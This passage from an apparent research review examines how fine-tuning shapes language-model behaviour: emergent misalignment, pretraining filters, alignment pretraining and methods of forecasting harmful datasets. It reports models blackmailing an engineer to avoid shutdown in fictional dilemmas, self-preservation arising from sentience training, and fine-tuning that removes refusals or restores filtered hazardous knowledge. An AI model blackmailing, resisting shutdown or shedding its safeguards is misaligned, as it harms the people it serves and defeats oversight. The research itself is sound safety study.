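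The teaching version of the insecure-code data should be a good test of whether persona or resemblance is the better explanation, because it differs from the harmful version only in the user's stated reason. The contrast between the two versions in GPT-4o first made a persona seem likely, but Nadaf couldn't reproduce it in the 14-billion-parameter model, which has the strongest evidence for a persona subspace. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of that model's answers were misaligned after training on the harmful version, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

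Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one. If a model infers from its data that the speaker is bad, bad behaviour on several subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one. On Nadaf's main measure, the probability of misaligned answers rose by more than the separate effects of the four subjects could explain. On a second measure, which also took account of the probability of good answers, the result went in the opposite direction. The share of misaligned answers was 26.9% with four subjects and 15.4% on average with one, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Together, these results weakly favour the persona account.

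Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each account with different code, data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet compare them fairly. A fairer test would fine-tune one pretrained model and its post-trained version on matched advice and code versions of the same harmful content. Researchers could extract a persona subspace from the pretrained model before fine-tuning, then repeat the training with that subspace removed from the activations. The result would best support the persona account if removing the subspace prevented broad misalignment in both formats and left the narrow behaviour intact. If removal worked only for the advice format, the subspace would be more related to conversation than to character.

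## Behaviours that need much more training, and the role of pretraining data

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning changes a model more than the training data require. In other cases, even extensive fine-tuning changes a model less than its developers want. The behaviour may depend on facts the model lacks, or on a skill with many parts that it hasn't learned. The model may also learn the behaviour but show it only in situations that resemble the training data.

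### Learning new facts

A model can need many repetitions to learn a simple fact by fine-tuning, and may still know it in only one direction. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, taught people and language models the same invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill, for example Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt, from best to worst. The learners saw true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, and each pair of names always came in the same order. They might see "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein", but never a statement that named Einstein before Lincoln.

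Three models with 67 or 70 billion parameters took 35 passes through the statements to exceed 90% accuracy, while people took ten. When the statements were in the prompt instead, the same models needed only two passes. The figure of 35 depends on the learning rate and other settings.

After 75 passes, the fine-tuned models made no mistakes on the statements they had trained on, but they did no better than guessing on the same pairs with the names swapped. People scored 86% to 90% on the full test, which also included pairs that were not neighbours in the ranking, and the fine-tuned models scored 73% to 79%. The ranges reflect different versions of the ranking. The comparison slightly favours people because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 participants for not learning the original statements well enough.

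Models of this size surely know that if Lincoln is better than Einstein, then Einstein is worse than Lincoln, and they did better on the test when the statements were in the prompt. Fine-tuning apparently stored each fact in a form the models could use only in the trained order. More passes over the original statements probably would not have helped, since the models had already learned them perfectly, but adding a few statements with the names swapped probably would have. The choice of training examples can therefore determine whether a model learns the same knowledge easily or not at all.

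The models' earlier expectations also mattered. The models scored about six points lower when the ranking put Presley above Einstein. People showed a slightly smaller difference, which could have been due to chance.

Researchers have known about this one-way learning, called the reversal curse, since at least 2023. Newer work suggests that the format of training data affects how well models learn facts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude on the contents of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Some versions trained on documents that resembled pretraining text, and others on the same information written as questions and answers. Every kind of document led to better recall and fewer invented answers than its chat version. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to picking up facts from documents,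 whereas chats full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. These results don't show that documents would fix the reversal curse, because recalling a fact is easier than reversing it.

### Good behaviour that stays in its training context

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mostly to gaps in safety training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own through software tools. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. This explanation fits the results of one test, in which Claude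 Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15% after training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation in similar dilemmas. Transcripts in which it also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

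A dataset much less similar to the original test worked better. In it, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the model answers carefully, with nothing to tempt the AI itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved results on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas faced by the AI, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The quality of the answers was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

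The dilemma transcripts are ambiguous in the same way as the datasets of bad medical advice. A model that resists blackmail in every example may have become more ethical or learned how to act in this type of scenario. Models trained on bad medical advice tended to change broadly, while those trained on the dilemma transcripts changed narrowly. One possible reason is that harmful advice from an assistant is surprising and so gives strong evidence about its character, while good behaviour gives little because the model already assigned it a high probability. If so, the explanations may have supplied some of the missing evidence. This is a guess, because the two sets of experiments used different models and data.

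Superficial features of the training context can limit where a model behaves well. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary safety conversations, varied the system prompts and added descriptions of software tools. The tools were not useful for the users' requests, but training on these conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less hopeful. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it is compatible with the earlier findings, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets before finding their best one. Developers apparently have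 to search for training that generalises broadly and can't assume that any set of good examples will do.

### Reasoning from two tokens

A skill with many parts should be hard to teach because the training data have to cover every part, as with Donoway and colleagues' imaginary learner of separate concepts. The chess rankings contain a small example. To compare Lincoln with Kennedy, a model has to reverse one fact and combine it with another, and the fine-tuned models did only moderately well on such pairs. They did better on the names at the top and bottom of the ranking, but this may not require combining facts, because a model could guess that someone who wins every comparison in the training data would beat someone who loses every one.

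Mathematical reasoning looks like a much bigger skill of this kind, because solving a hard problem involves planning, calculating, noticing mistakes and starting again. Developers often improve it with long runs of reinforcement learning. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) matched much of that improvement without further training by setting the first two tokens of a pretrained model's answers.

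For Olmo-3-7B, the two tokens were a full stop with two line breaks and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 72% to 87% when its answers began with "Alright" and a comma. This is a very small signal, since two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most about 33 bits of information.

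The researchers found these cues without looking at any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to produce. For each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 practice problems, and they chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most.

Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. In Olmo, it raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could explain. If answers with that opening are right 78% of the time and overall accuracy is 42%, the remaining answers must be right about 36% of the time. Using the opening in 65% of answers would then raise accuracy to

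0.65 × 78% + 0.35 × 36% ≈ 63%

with no change in how the model continues after any opening. Other good openings may explain much of the remaining gain. When Wang and colleagues let the pretrained model continue openings written by the reinforcement-trained one, it reached the same accuracy as that model.

Longer answers explain only part of the effect. The cue increased the average length of Olmo's answers from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings led to answers about twice as long as those with the cue, yet accuracy was below the model's normal level.

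The cue's effect came from the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic worked reasoning in Olmo's mid-training data, which is higher-quality text that developers use late in pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this data and trained the model on it. When "Chicken" also replaced "Okay" in the fixed opening, this model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited version. On one problem, the model trained on unedited data followed the "Chicken" opening with a made-up question about chicken nuggets. The word's meaning evidently mattered much less than what had followed it in training.

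"Okay" also still worked in the edited model, at 38.3%. It had already improved accuracy before mid-training, so removing it from that stage alone did not break the association.

The method failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where none of the openings tested worked as a cue. Earlier researchers had found that reinforcement learning did little for the reasoning of Llama models but helped more after extra pretraining on mathematics. Llama may therefore lack some parts of the skill, while Olmo and Qwen had them but seldom used them.

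How hard a behaviour looks is thus a poor guide to how much training it needs. In these experiments, two tokens brought out much of a model's ability in competition mathematics, but 75 passes through the data didn't teach a model to swap two names in a sentence, which most people would expect it to learn far sooner.

### Filtering facts out of the pretraining data

The "chicken" experiment changed a model's training history and then measured the effect, much as Dunlap and Stephens did with fruit flies. Other researchers have changed the pretraining data to make unwanted behaviour less likely or harder to bring out.

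In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge by filtering pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them they filtered out documents about biology that someone could misuse. The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8% to 9% of documents. A more selective version used a small classifier late in pretraining to keep harmless documents that the stricter filter would have discarded.

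O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the models trained on filtered data did much worse than a model trained on unfiltered data, with no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

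O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

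Filtering changed the models' knowledge, their starting behaviour, and the amount of fine-tuning needed to change that behaviour. It is therefore the closest of these experiments to a direct test of preparedness. It also helps explain why refusals are much easier to remove. Ten harmful examples can be enough when a model already has the relevant knowledge, but no small set of examples contains the thousands of facts that a filtered model lacks.

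The filtered models had still learned how to use such facts, and they did well when O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt. No defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could run it for longer. The researchers think collecting good training text may be the greater obstacle, because the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

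They also tried training on deliberately false biology as an extra defence. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) later described a method that, instead of filtering out such knowledge, confines it to modules that developers can switch on or off.

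Filtering seems to work less well against bad tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data. They suggest that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, but can develop a tendency such as rudeness without those documents because it doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

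### Pretraining on text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers tried to change a disposition, again in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied only the pretraining data about AI, then gave the models short scenarios with a good and a bad option. The table shows how often each model, before post-training, chose the bad option when the prompt introduced it as an AI assistant.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios from a textbook |
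|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the data. They included news articles, research papers and stories about AIs in scenarios like those in the middle column. None covered the textbook scenarios, so the last column shows whether the effect spread to new scenarios. The effect of the documents about aligned AI spread, but the effect of those about misaligned AI did not. The aligned documents often described an AI that considered the bad option and explained why it rejected it, much like the explained choices that worked best for Kutasov and colleagues.

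Post-training on about two million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the difference but did not remove it. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The harm from documents about misaligned AI did not last, and the model trained on them ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text.

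The researchers then fine-tuned the models on another 730 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, and each stayed at roughly the same level. This counts against the idea that further training generally returns a model to its pretrained behaviour. Adding the aligned documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout, with 15.2% bad choices after post-training compared with 13.2%.

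The documents clearly changed the models' starting behaviour. There is no evidence that they changed how much fine-tuning it takes to make a model misaligned, since all four models became misaligned after training on harmful advice. But the published comparison covers only the end of that training, so it would not show whether the model with the best start took longer to change. The researchers also pretrained each version only once, and their test, a choice between two written options, is a simple measure of how a model would act.

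### Documents that link two behaviours

Earlier training can also change the effect of later fine-tuning without first changing the model's behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they trained on beforehand.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can create an unwanted link of this kind. They invented three characters with two behaviours each. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. For each character, they generated 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, and mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B on this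 mixture, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours, such as the rubber-duck style.

Training on the documents alone or fine-tuning alone never produced the other behaviour in 100 test responses per condition. Doing both produced it in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and the character. For example, a model trained on documents about Ducky and then fine-tuned on cheerful science lessons began telling users to let their friendships go.

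Training on a similar behaviour had much less effect. For example, Hahm and colleagues took the Qwen models trained on the documents and fine-tuned them to explain science like a schoolteacher or like Mickey Mouse. The linked behaviour then appeared in 0% to 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after the matching fine-tuning. This selectivity is less surprising for one character, who likes owls and acacia trees, because the instructions for generating the documents stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The instructions for Ducky contained no such rule, yet the rate was still only 0% to 4%.

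The links could also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents that paired the linked behaviour with a new one, and confirmed that no document described both the new behaviour and the one they would fine-tune on.

| Behaviour in the fine-tuning data | Linked to it in some documents | Linked only to the middle behaviour | Rate of the last behaviour after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | Naming Gumi as a favourite city | 100% |
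| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | Wanting a giant structure built around the star Polaris | 71% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | Recommending whisky as a present for classmates | 64% |

These models combined information across documents better than the chess rankings would suggest. Thousands of varied documents probably teach a connection better than eight fixed sentences, although the tests are also very different, since one measures behaviour and the other true-or-false judgements. The links did not always work in both directions. Fine-tuning on the desire to conquer humanity brought out the interest in quantum mechanics, but fine-tuning on discouraging friendships did not bring out the rubber-duck style.

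In this experiment, the documents changed the connection between behaviours but left the starting behaviour almost unchanged. They also changed the effect of fine-tuning. About 63 gradient steps on rubber-duck lessons had a large effect on the model's advice about friendship with the documents and no effect without them. Hahm and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of lessons that would work, so it is unknown how much the documents changed preparedness.

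The links were partly visible before fine-tuning. When a system prompt asked for the rubber-duck style or one of the other fine-tuned behaviours, the linked behaviour appeared in 45% to 56% of responses on average. Training the model against the linked behaviour beforehand prevented it from appearing after fine-tuning, but this requires knowing in advance which behaviour to train against.

The results support the view that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour can change a model's behaviour broadly because the model has learned which traits go together in text. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens by accident, because the invented documents made up half of the text in a short training stage just before fine-tuning. In ordinary pretraining, documents about any one character would be a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens.

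## Predicting which unsafe behaviours are prepared

When Betley and colleagues told their Terminator model that the year was 1984, it sometimes adopted the murderous goals of the first film. This is easy to explain afterwards, but benevolent behaviour would also have been easy to explain. In a later film the benevolent Terminator protects the heroine in 1984, and in the fine-tuning data he said he had been protecting her since 1973. Betley and colleagues offer no general theory of how a narrow dataset will generalise, and they warn that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it.

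A prediction about which behaviours are prepared is circular if it relies on the fine-tuning outcome, so it has to use another measurement, such as the model's activations or the contents of its pretraining data. Researchers have to rank the behaviours before fine-tuning the model on them, and test the ranking method on behaviours they did not use to develop it. They also need more than a few behaviours, because a random ranking of three is exactly right one time in six.

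Researchers have tried to predict which behaviour a model will learn fastest, which prompts a given dataset will affect, and which datasets will cause broad harm. A method can do well at one of these and be useless for another. For instance, someone might correctly predict that training on bad medical advice will corrupt a model's answers about money more than its translations, without knowing whether the model learns deception with less training than flattery.

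### Which behaviour a model learns fastest

Limited-parameter fine-tuning, the method behind Kane and colleagues' experiments, comes closest to Seligman's original question. An auditor collects a few hundred examples of an assistant blatantly showing a behaviour, picks a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters, and freezes the rest. The auditor then trains the model for 100 steps. Every ten steps, a judge model scores its replies to prompts that were not in the training set. Finally, the auditor repeats the training with all the trainable parameters free and calculates

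ratio = (score after training a fraction *p*) / (score after training all of them)

The division is needed because some behaviours reach a higher score than others even with unrestricted training. A ratio means little by itself, so the auditor compares it with the ratios for other behaviours in the same model or for the same behaviour in other models.

The earlier results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were ratios of this kind, with 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two habits. If unrestricted training had brought each habit to a score of 80 out of 100, restricted training would have brought the false claims to about 51 and left the other two at zero.

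The ratio doesn't subtract the score the model had before any training. A behaviour that starts at 20 and reaches 30 with restricted training and 80 with full training has a ratio of 0.38, although restricted training produced only a sixth of the gain from full training. This hardly affects the Qwen result, because before training the model's answers to the test prompts showed no sign of false claims about running code.

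Independent evidence about what Qwen would do also came from another research team's earlier, large automated search for prompts that make models behave strangely. The search found prompts that led Qwen to claim it had run code, but none that led it to lash out or recommend drugs. The fine-tuning result agrees with this measurement, which involved no fine-tuning, and a test of preparedness needs that kind of agreement. But Kane and colleagues knew the search results when they chose the three behaviours, and a random guess among the three would be right a third of the time.

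Kane and colleagues compared Gemma3-27b-it's distress with other behaviours, and also compared Gemma with two control models that do not show distress, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Training 15% to 25% of the adapter was enough to recover Gemma's full level of distress, while the controls fell short of their own full levels at 25%. In the comparison between behaviours, Kane and colleagues describe 5% as enough for a comparable level in Gemma. The threshold evidently depends on how close to the full score a result has to be, so the contrast with the controls is more informative than any single percentage.

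Kane and colleagues also used a design much like Garcia and Koelling's. They fine-tuned each of their five Qwen3-8B models, which all had different built-in bad habits, on examples of each of the five habits separately. When 5% of the parameters were free to change, four of the models recovered nearly all of their own habit but not of the others. The lazy model was again the exception. It differed most from its control when 10% to 50% of the parameters were free, so an auditor who tried only 5% could have wrongly concluded that it wasn't lazy.

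In a further test, the method worked on seven models that other researchers had built, even though the training examples were related to each model's hidden habit rather than direct examples of it. For instance, a model that was sceptical of AI laws was trained on replies that dismissed internal safety checks. Kane and colleagues chose the seven from a set of 13, keeping only those that clearly showed their habit when prompted to. They fixed this rule in advance, but it excluded the models trained in flattery and secret loyalty, among others. The result therefore doesn't show how often the method would detect a subtle habit.

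Whether any of this is prediction is debatable. If preparedness means how little training a behaviour takes, then training a model a little and looking at the result measures preparedness early. Similarly, someone who gives a rat one trial and sees an aversion has measured fast learning without predicting it. Early measurement is still useful, and a run on the 8-billion-parameter models took at most an hour and a half on one processor. But early measurement can't show why the behaviour was easy to learn.

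The method would count as prediction if its result in one unit could be used to predict a different outcome. For example, the ratio at 5% of the parameters might predict how many examples a behaviour needs when all the parameters are free, or which bad habits appear after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Kane and colleagues tested neither, and mostly used the ratio to detect whether a model already has a behaviour in some context the auditor doesn't know about.

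For that purpose, the method's main limit is that the auditor must think of the behaviour first in order to supply examples of it. A positive result also doesn't show which context triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Which prompts a dataset will affect

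Emergent misalignment is uneven, and some of the unevenness is visible before training. Li and colleagues ran the original model on the prompts in a harmful dataset and averaged the activations at one layer to get a central point, *c*. They then ran the same model on 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and calculated how far each prompt's activation *a* was from the centre:

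distance = 1 − cos(*a*, *c*)

The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, so prompts that the model represents much like the training data have a distance near zero. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the harmful dataset and scored how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones that already drew more evil answers.

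This is a real prediction because it uses only the original model and the training data. It will probably work somewhat less well in practice, for two reasons. Li and colleagues reported the result for the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers also worked. They also averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise, so distance is probably less reliable for any single prompt.

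Open-ended prompts are a more serious complication, because a request for a poem leaves a model more room to misbehave than a request for a translation. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, more open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness could explain some of the apparent effect of distance. For insecure code, open-endedness and distance were not strongly linked, yet distance still predicted evilness.

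Distance also did not predict how answers changed when Li and colleagues paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores did better, but fitting it requires a model that is already misaligned.

Zhang and colleagues' method also requires someone to fine-tune the model and score many of its answers before predicting the rest, which limits its use as a forecast. They measured how strongly each test prompt's activation, taken before fine-tuning, pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a statistical model to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from these measurements. On prompts left out of the fitting, it explained 20% to 50% of the variance in scores, equivalent to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.71. Activations from the pretrained model and the chat model both worked. This is good evidence that the original model's representation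 of a prompt affects how fine-tuning changes the model's answers to it.

Nadaf tried to forecast the effect of a whole training run from its first gradient step. For each test prompt, Nadaf took one misaligned and one aligned answer and defined the margin as

margin = log *p*(misaligned answer) − log *p*(aligned answer)

The gradient of this margin gives the direction to move the weights to make misalignment more likely on that prompt. Multiplying the gradient by the direction of the first step, weight by weight, and adding up the results estimates how much that step will raise the margin. Across 75 groups of prompts, these estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes in margin at checkpoints up to step 375.

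Most of that correlation comes from how easily each prompt's margin moves, regardless of the training data. The estimates for insecure code and for the teaching version of the same code correlated at 0.99 across prompts. When Nadaf compared datasets on a common scale, ordinary harmless chat had a higher average (0.0233) than insecure code (0.0192). An auditor who used the first step to decide which dataset was more dangerous would have picked the wrong one. Nadaf tested only one model.

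A forecast can correlate highly with the results just because some prompts are easy to move. To show more than that, it has to predict which dataset will move which prompts. This corresponds to the difference between a noticeable cue and a selective association in Garcia's experiments.

### Which datasets cause broad harm

Researchers can screen a dataset by checking its text against persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil. They usually find these vectors by comparing two system prompts, much as Nadaf did. They then run the dataset's answers through the model before fine-tuning and measure how far the activations lie along each direction. Fine-tuning on a dataset that lies far along the evil direction should make the model more evil.

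*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tried this with eight undesirable traits on two sets of training text that taught the same false claims in different styles. Only sycophancy distinguished the two sets for every claim. This signal may not have reflected misalignment, because the instructions for generating one set required asserting each claim without qualification, which is already a compliant way to write. The method can also detect only traits that researchers chose in advance.

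The existence of a persona vector doesn't show that a behaviour is prepared either. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found these vectors for all four traits they studied, in two model families. If every trait has one, we can't use its presence to tell behaviours that are easy to elicit from those that are hard.

Persona vectors can also be used to rank individual training examples by how harmful they are. *Concept Influence* (2026) tests such a ranking by removing the examples ranked most harmful, retraining the model and measuring its traits. If the ranking is right, removing these examples should lower the scores for evil and sycophancy more than removing those ranked least harmful.

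A related method needs no list of traits. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged the activations that a whole dataset produced in an untrained model. They added this average, multiplied by a strength, to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and took the change in its answers as the forecast. The datasets looked harmless but were meant to give models a particular preference. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

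| Intended preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers did not fix these forecasts in advance, but tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. The predicted unsafe rates after training on secure and insecure code were almost identical, at 45.1% and 44.9%. The actual rates were 47.9% and 45.4%, so training on secure code led to slightly more unsafe behaviour on this test.

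Prompting takes even less compute and needs no access to activations. Researchers put a few training examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning the model, and see how its other answers change. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared this method with many other predictors. They fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time, covering 24 traits such as sycophancy, power-seeking and cooperation, and measured the effect on all the other traits. One pass through the data, or about seven gradient steps, had a measurable effect on the two Qwen models but not on Nemotron-3-Super-120B, so they trained that model for three passes.

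| Predictor of the change in other traits | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, pretrained Qwen3.5-9B | 0.67 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training that model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data chosen to teach no trait | 0.34 |
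| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | about 0.24 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, chat version of Qwen3.5-9B | 0.16 |

Examples in the prompt thus substituted for fine-tuning much better in the pretrained model than in its chat version. Post-training may have made the chat model less likely to continue patterns in a prompt. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that how much broad misalignment harmful examples in a prompt cause depends on whether the prompt frames them as something to continue. Testing a dangerous dataset by putting its examples in a prompt could therefore easily make it look safe.

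Hunter and colleagues' best predictor of how fine-tuning would affect a model was the effect of the same fine-tuning on other models. This suggests that many behaviours that are easy to shift in one model are also easy to shift in others, though part of the agreement may come from using the same fine-tuning examples. Every model was trained on the same fifty demonstrations of cooperation, which probably also show politeness, confidence and other traits.

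The fourth row of the table is a reason to be cautious about the others. Its forecast, that training on any trait will have the model's usual side effects, worked as well as the system prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, those side effects included refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less concern for the user. They moved the model towards its pretrained version, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits. This is consistent with fine-tuning partly undoing post-training, at least in this model.

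Some of the side effects would have been hard to guess. Training on cooperation made all three models comply with harmful requests more often, and training them to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation. Training on cooperation also made a model less agreeable, when we would expect the opposite from human psychology.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest test of whether harmful datasets can be identified in advance. The test has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure by more than harmless fine-tuning does. The final evaluation was on the five most capable models and on datasets that were not used to build the forecaster.

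Chen and colleagues score forecasts by the probability that a case where the failure appeared received a higher forecast than a case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. General-purpose language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly, while the team's own forecaster scored 0.801. It uses one model to investigate the dataset and another to rate how consistently the data push towards each failure. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how common the failure is in general and how often the target model shows it before training.

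Its probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 from always forecasting the overall rate of 22%.

The forecaster relies almost entirely on how strongly a dataset pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind, so its results are better evidence that a model can detect a bad dataset than that anyone can predict which failures a particular model is prepared for. Used alone as a predictor, the model's rate of misbehaviour before training scored 0.410, which is worse than guessing. This supports the earlier point that how often a model shows a behaviour is a poor guide to how easily it will learn it.

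Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and it is uncertain how well their results apply to open conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove risky examples from ordinary chat data, models usually did better on the multiple-choice test. In longer simulated conversations with one of the models, the advantage was too small to be clear. Every fine-tuning dataset they tested had about 1,000 examples, so the results don't show which failures need only ten examples.

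Models have no obvious advantage in forecasting their own generalisation. They scored 0.448 at this in Chen and colleagues' test, though comparing them with the best outside forecasters is slightly unfair because the self-forecasting models were weaker. Hunter and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the models' behaviour better than the models themselves did.

Training a model to make such forecasts helps, but not enough so far. An open model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on past results improved from 0.553 to 0.682, still well below their combined forecaster. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that training a model to predict its own behaviour improves the predictions but also changes the behaviour. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after the training, or they will compare the trained model's forecasts with how it behaved before.

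### Inoculation and surprising data

The idealised Bayesian learner needed fewer examples when each one was more surprising under its old behaviour. If real models learn similarly, making the same data less surprising should reduce its effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training with a system prompt requesting the unwanted behaviour, then removing the prompt at test time.

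In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained without a system prompt, it learned both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, it often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

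This could work because the instruction lowers the loss. Suppose that, without the instruction, the model would begin an answer in Spanish with a probability of 1/1,000. That first token then has a loss of about 10 bits, and training strongly pushes its probability up. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.15 bits. The gradient on the token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so it falls from 0.999 to 0.1. Since the model already gives the right answer in that context, training puts little pressure on it to change elsewhere.

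A similar prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, using a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. When tested without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on but very rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions.

The system prompt has to make the behaviour expected, which is evidence for the surprise explanation. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed. The simplest alternative explanation is that the model learns to misbehave whenever the system prompt is present, but in that case any fixed prompt should have worked.

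Tan and colleagues also changed a model's expectations by first training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when told that it was Bob and in capitals when told that it was Alice. When they then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, "You are Bob" suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals. Earlier training had therefore changed the effect of later training on identical answers, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim about preparedness.

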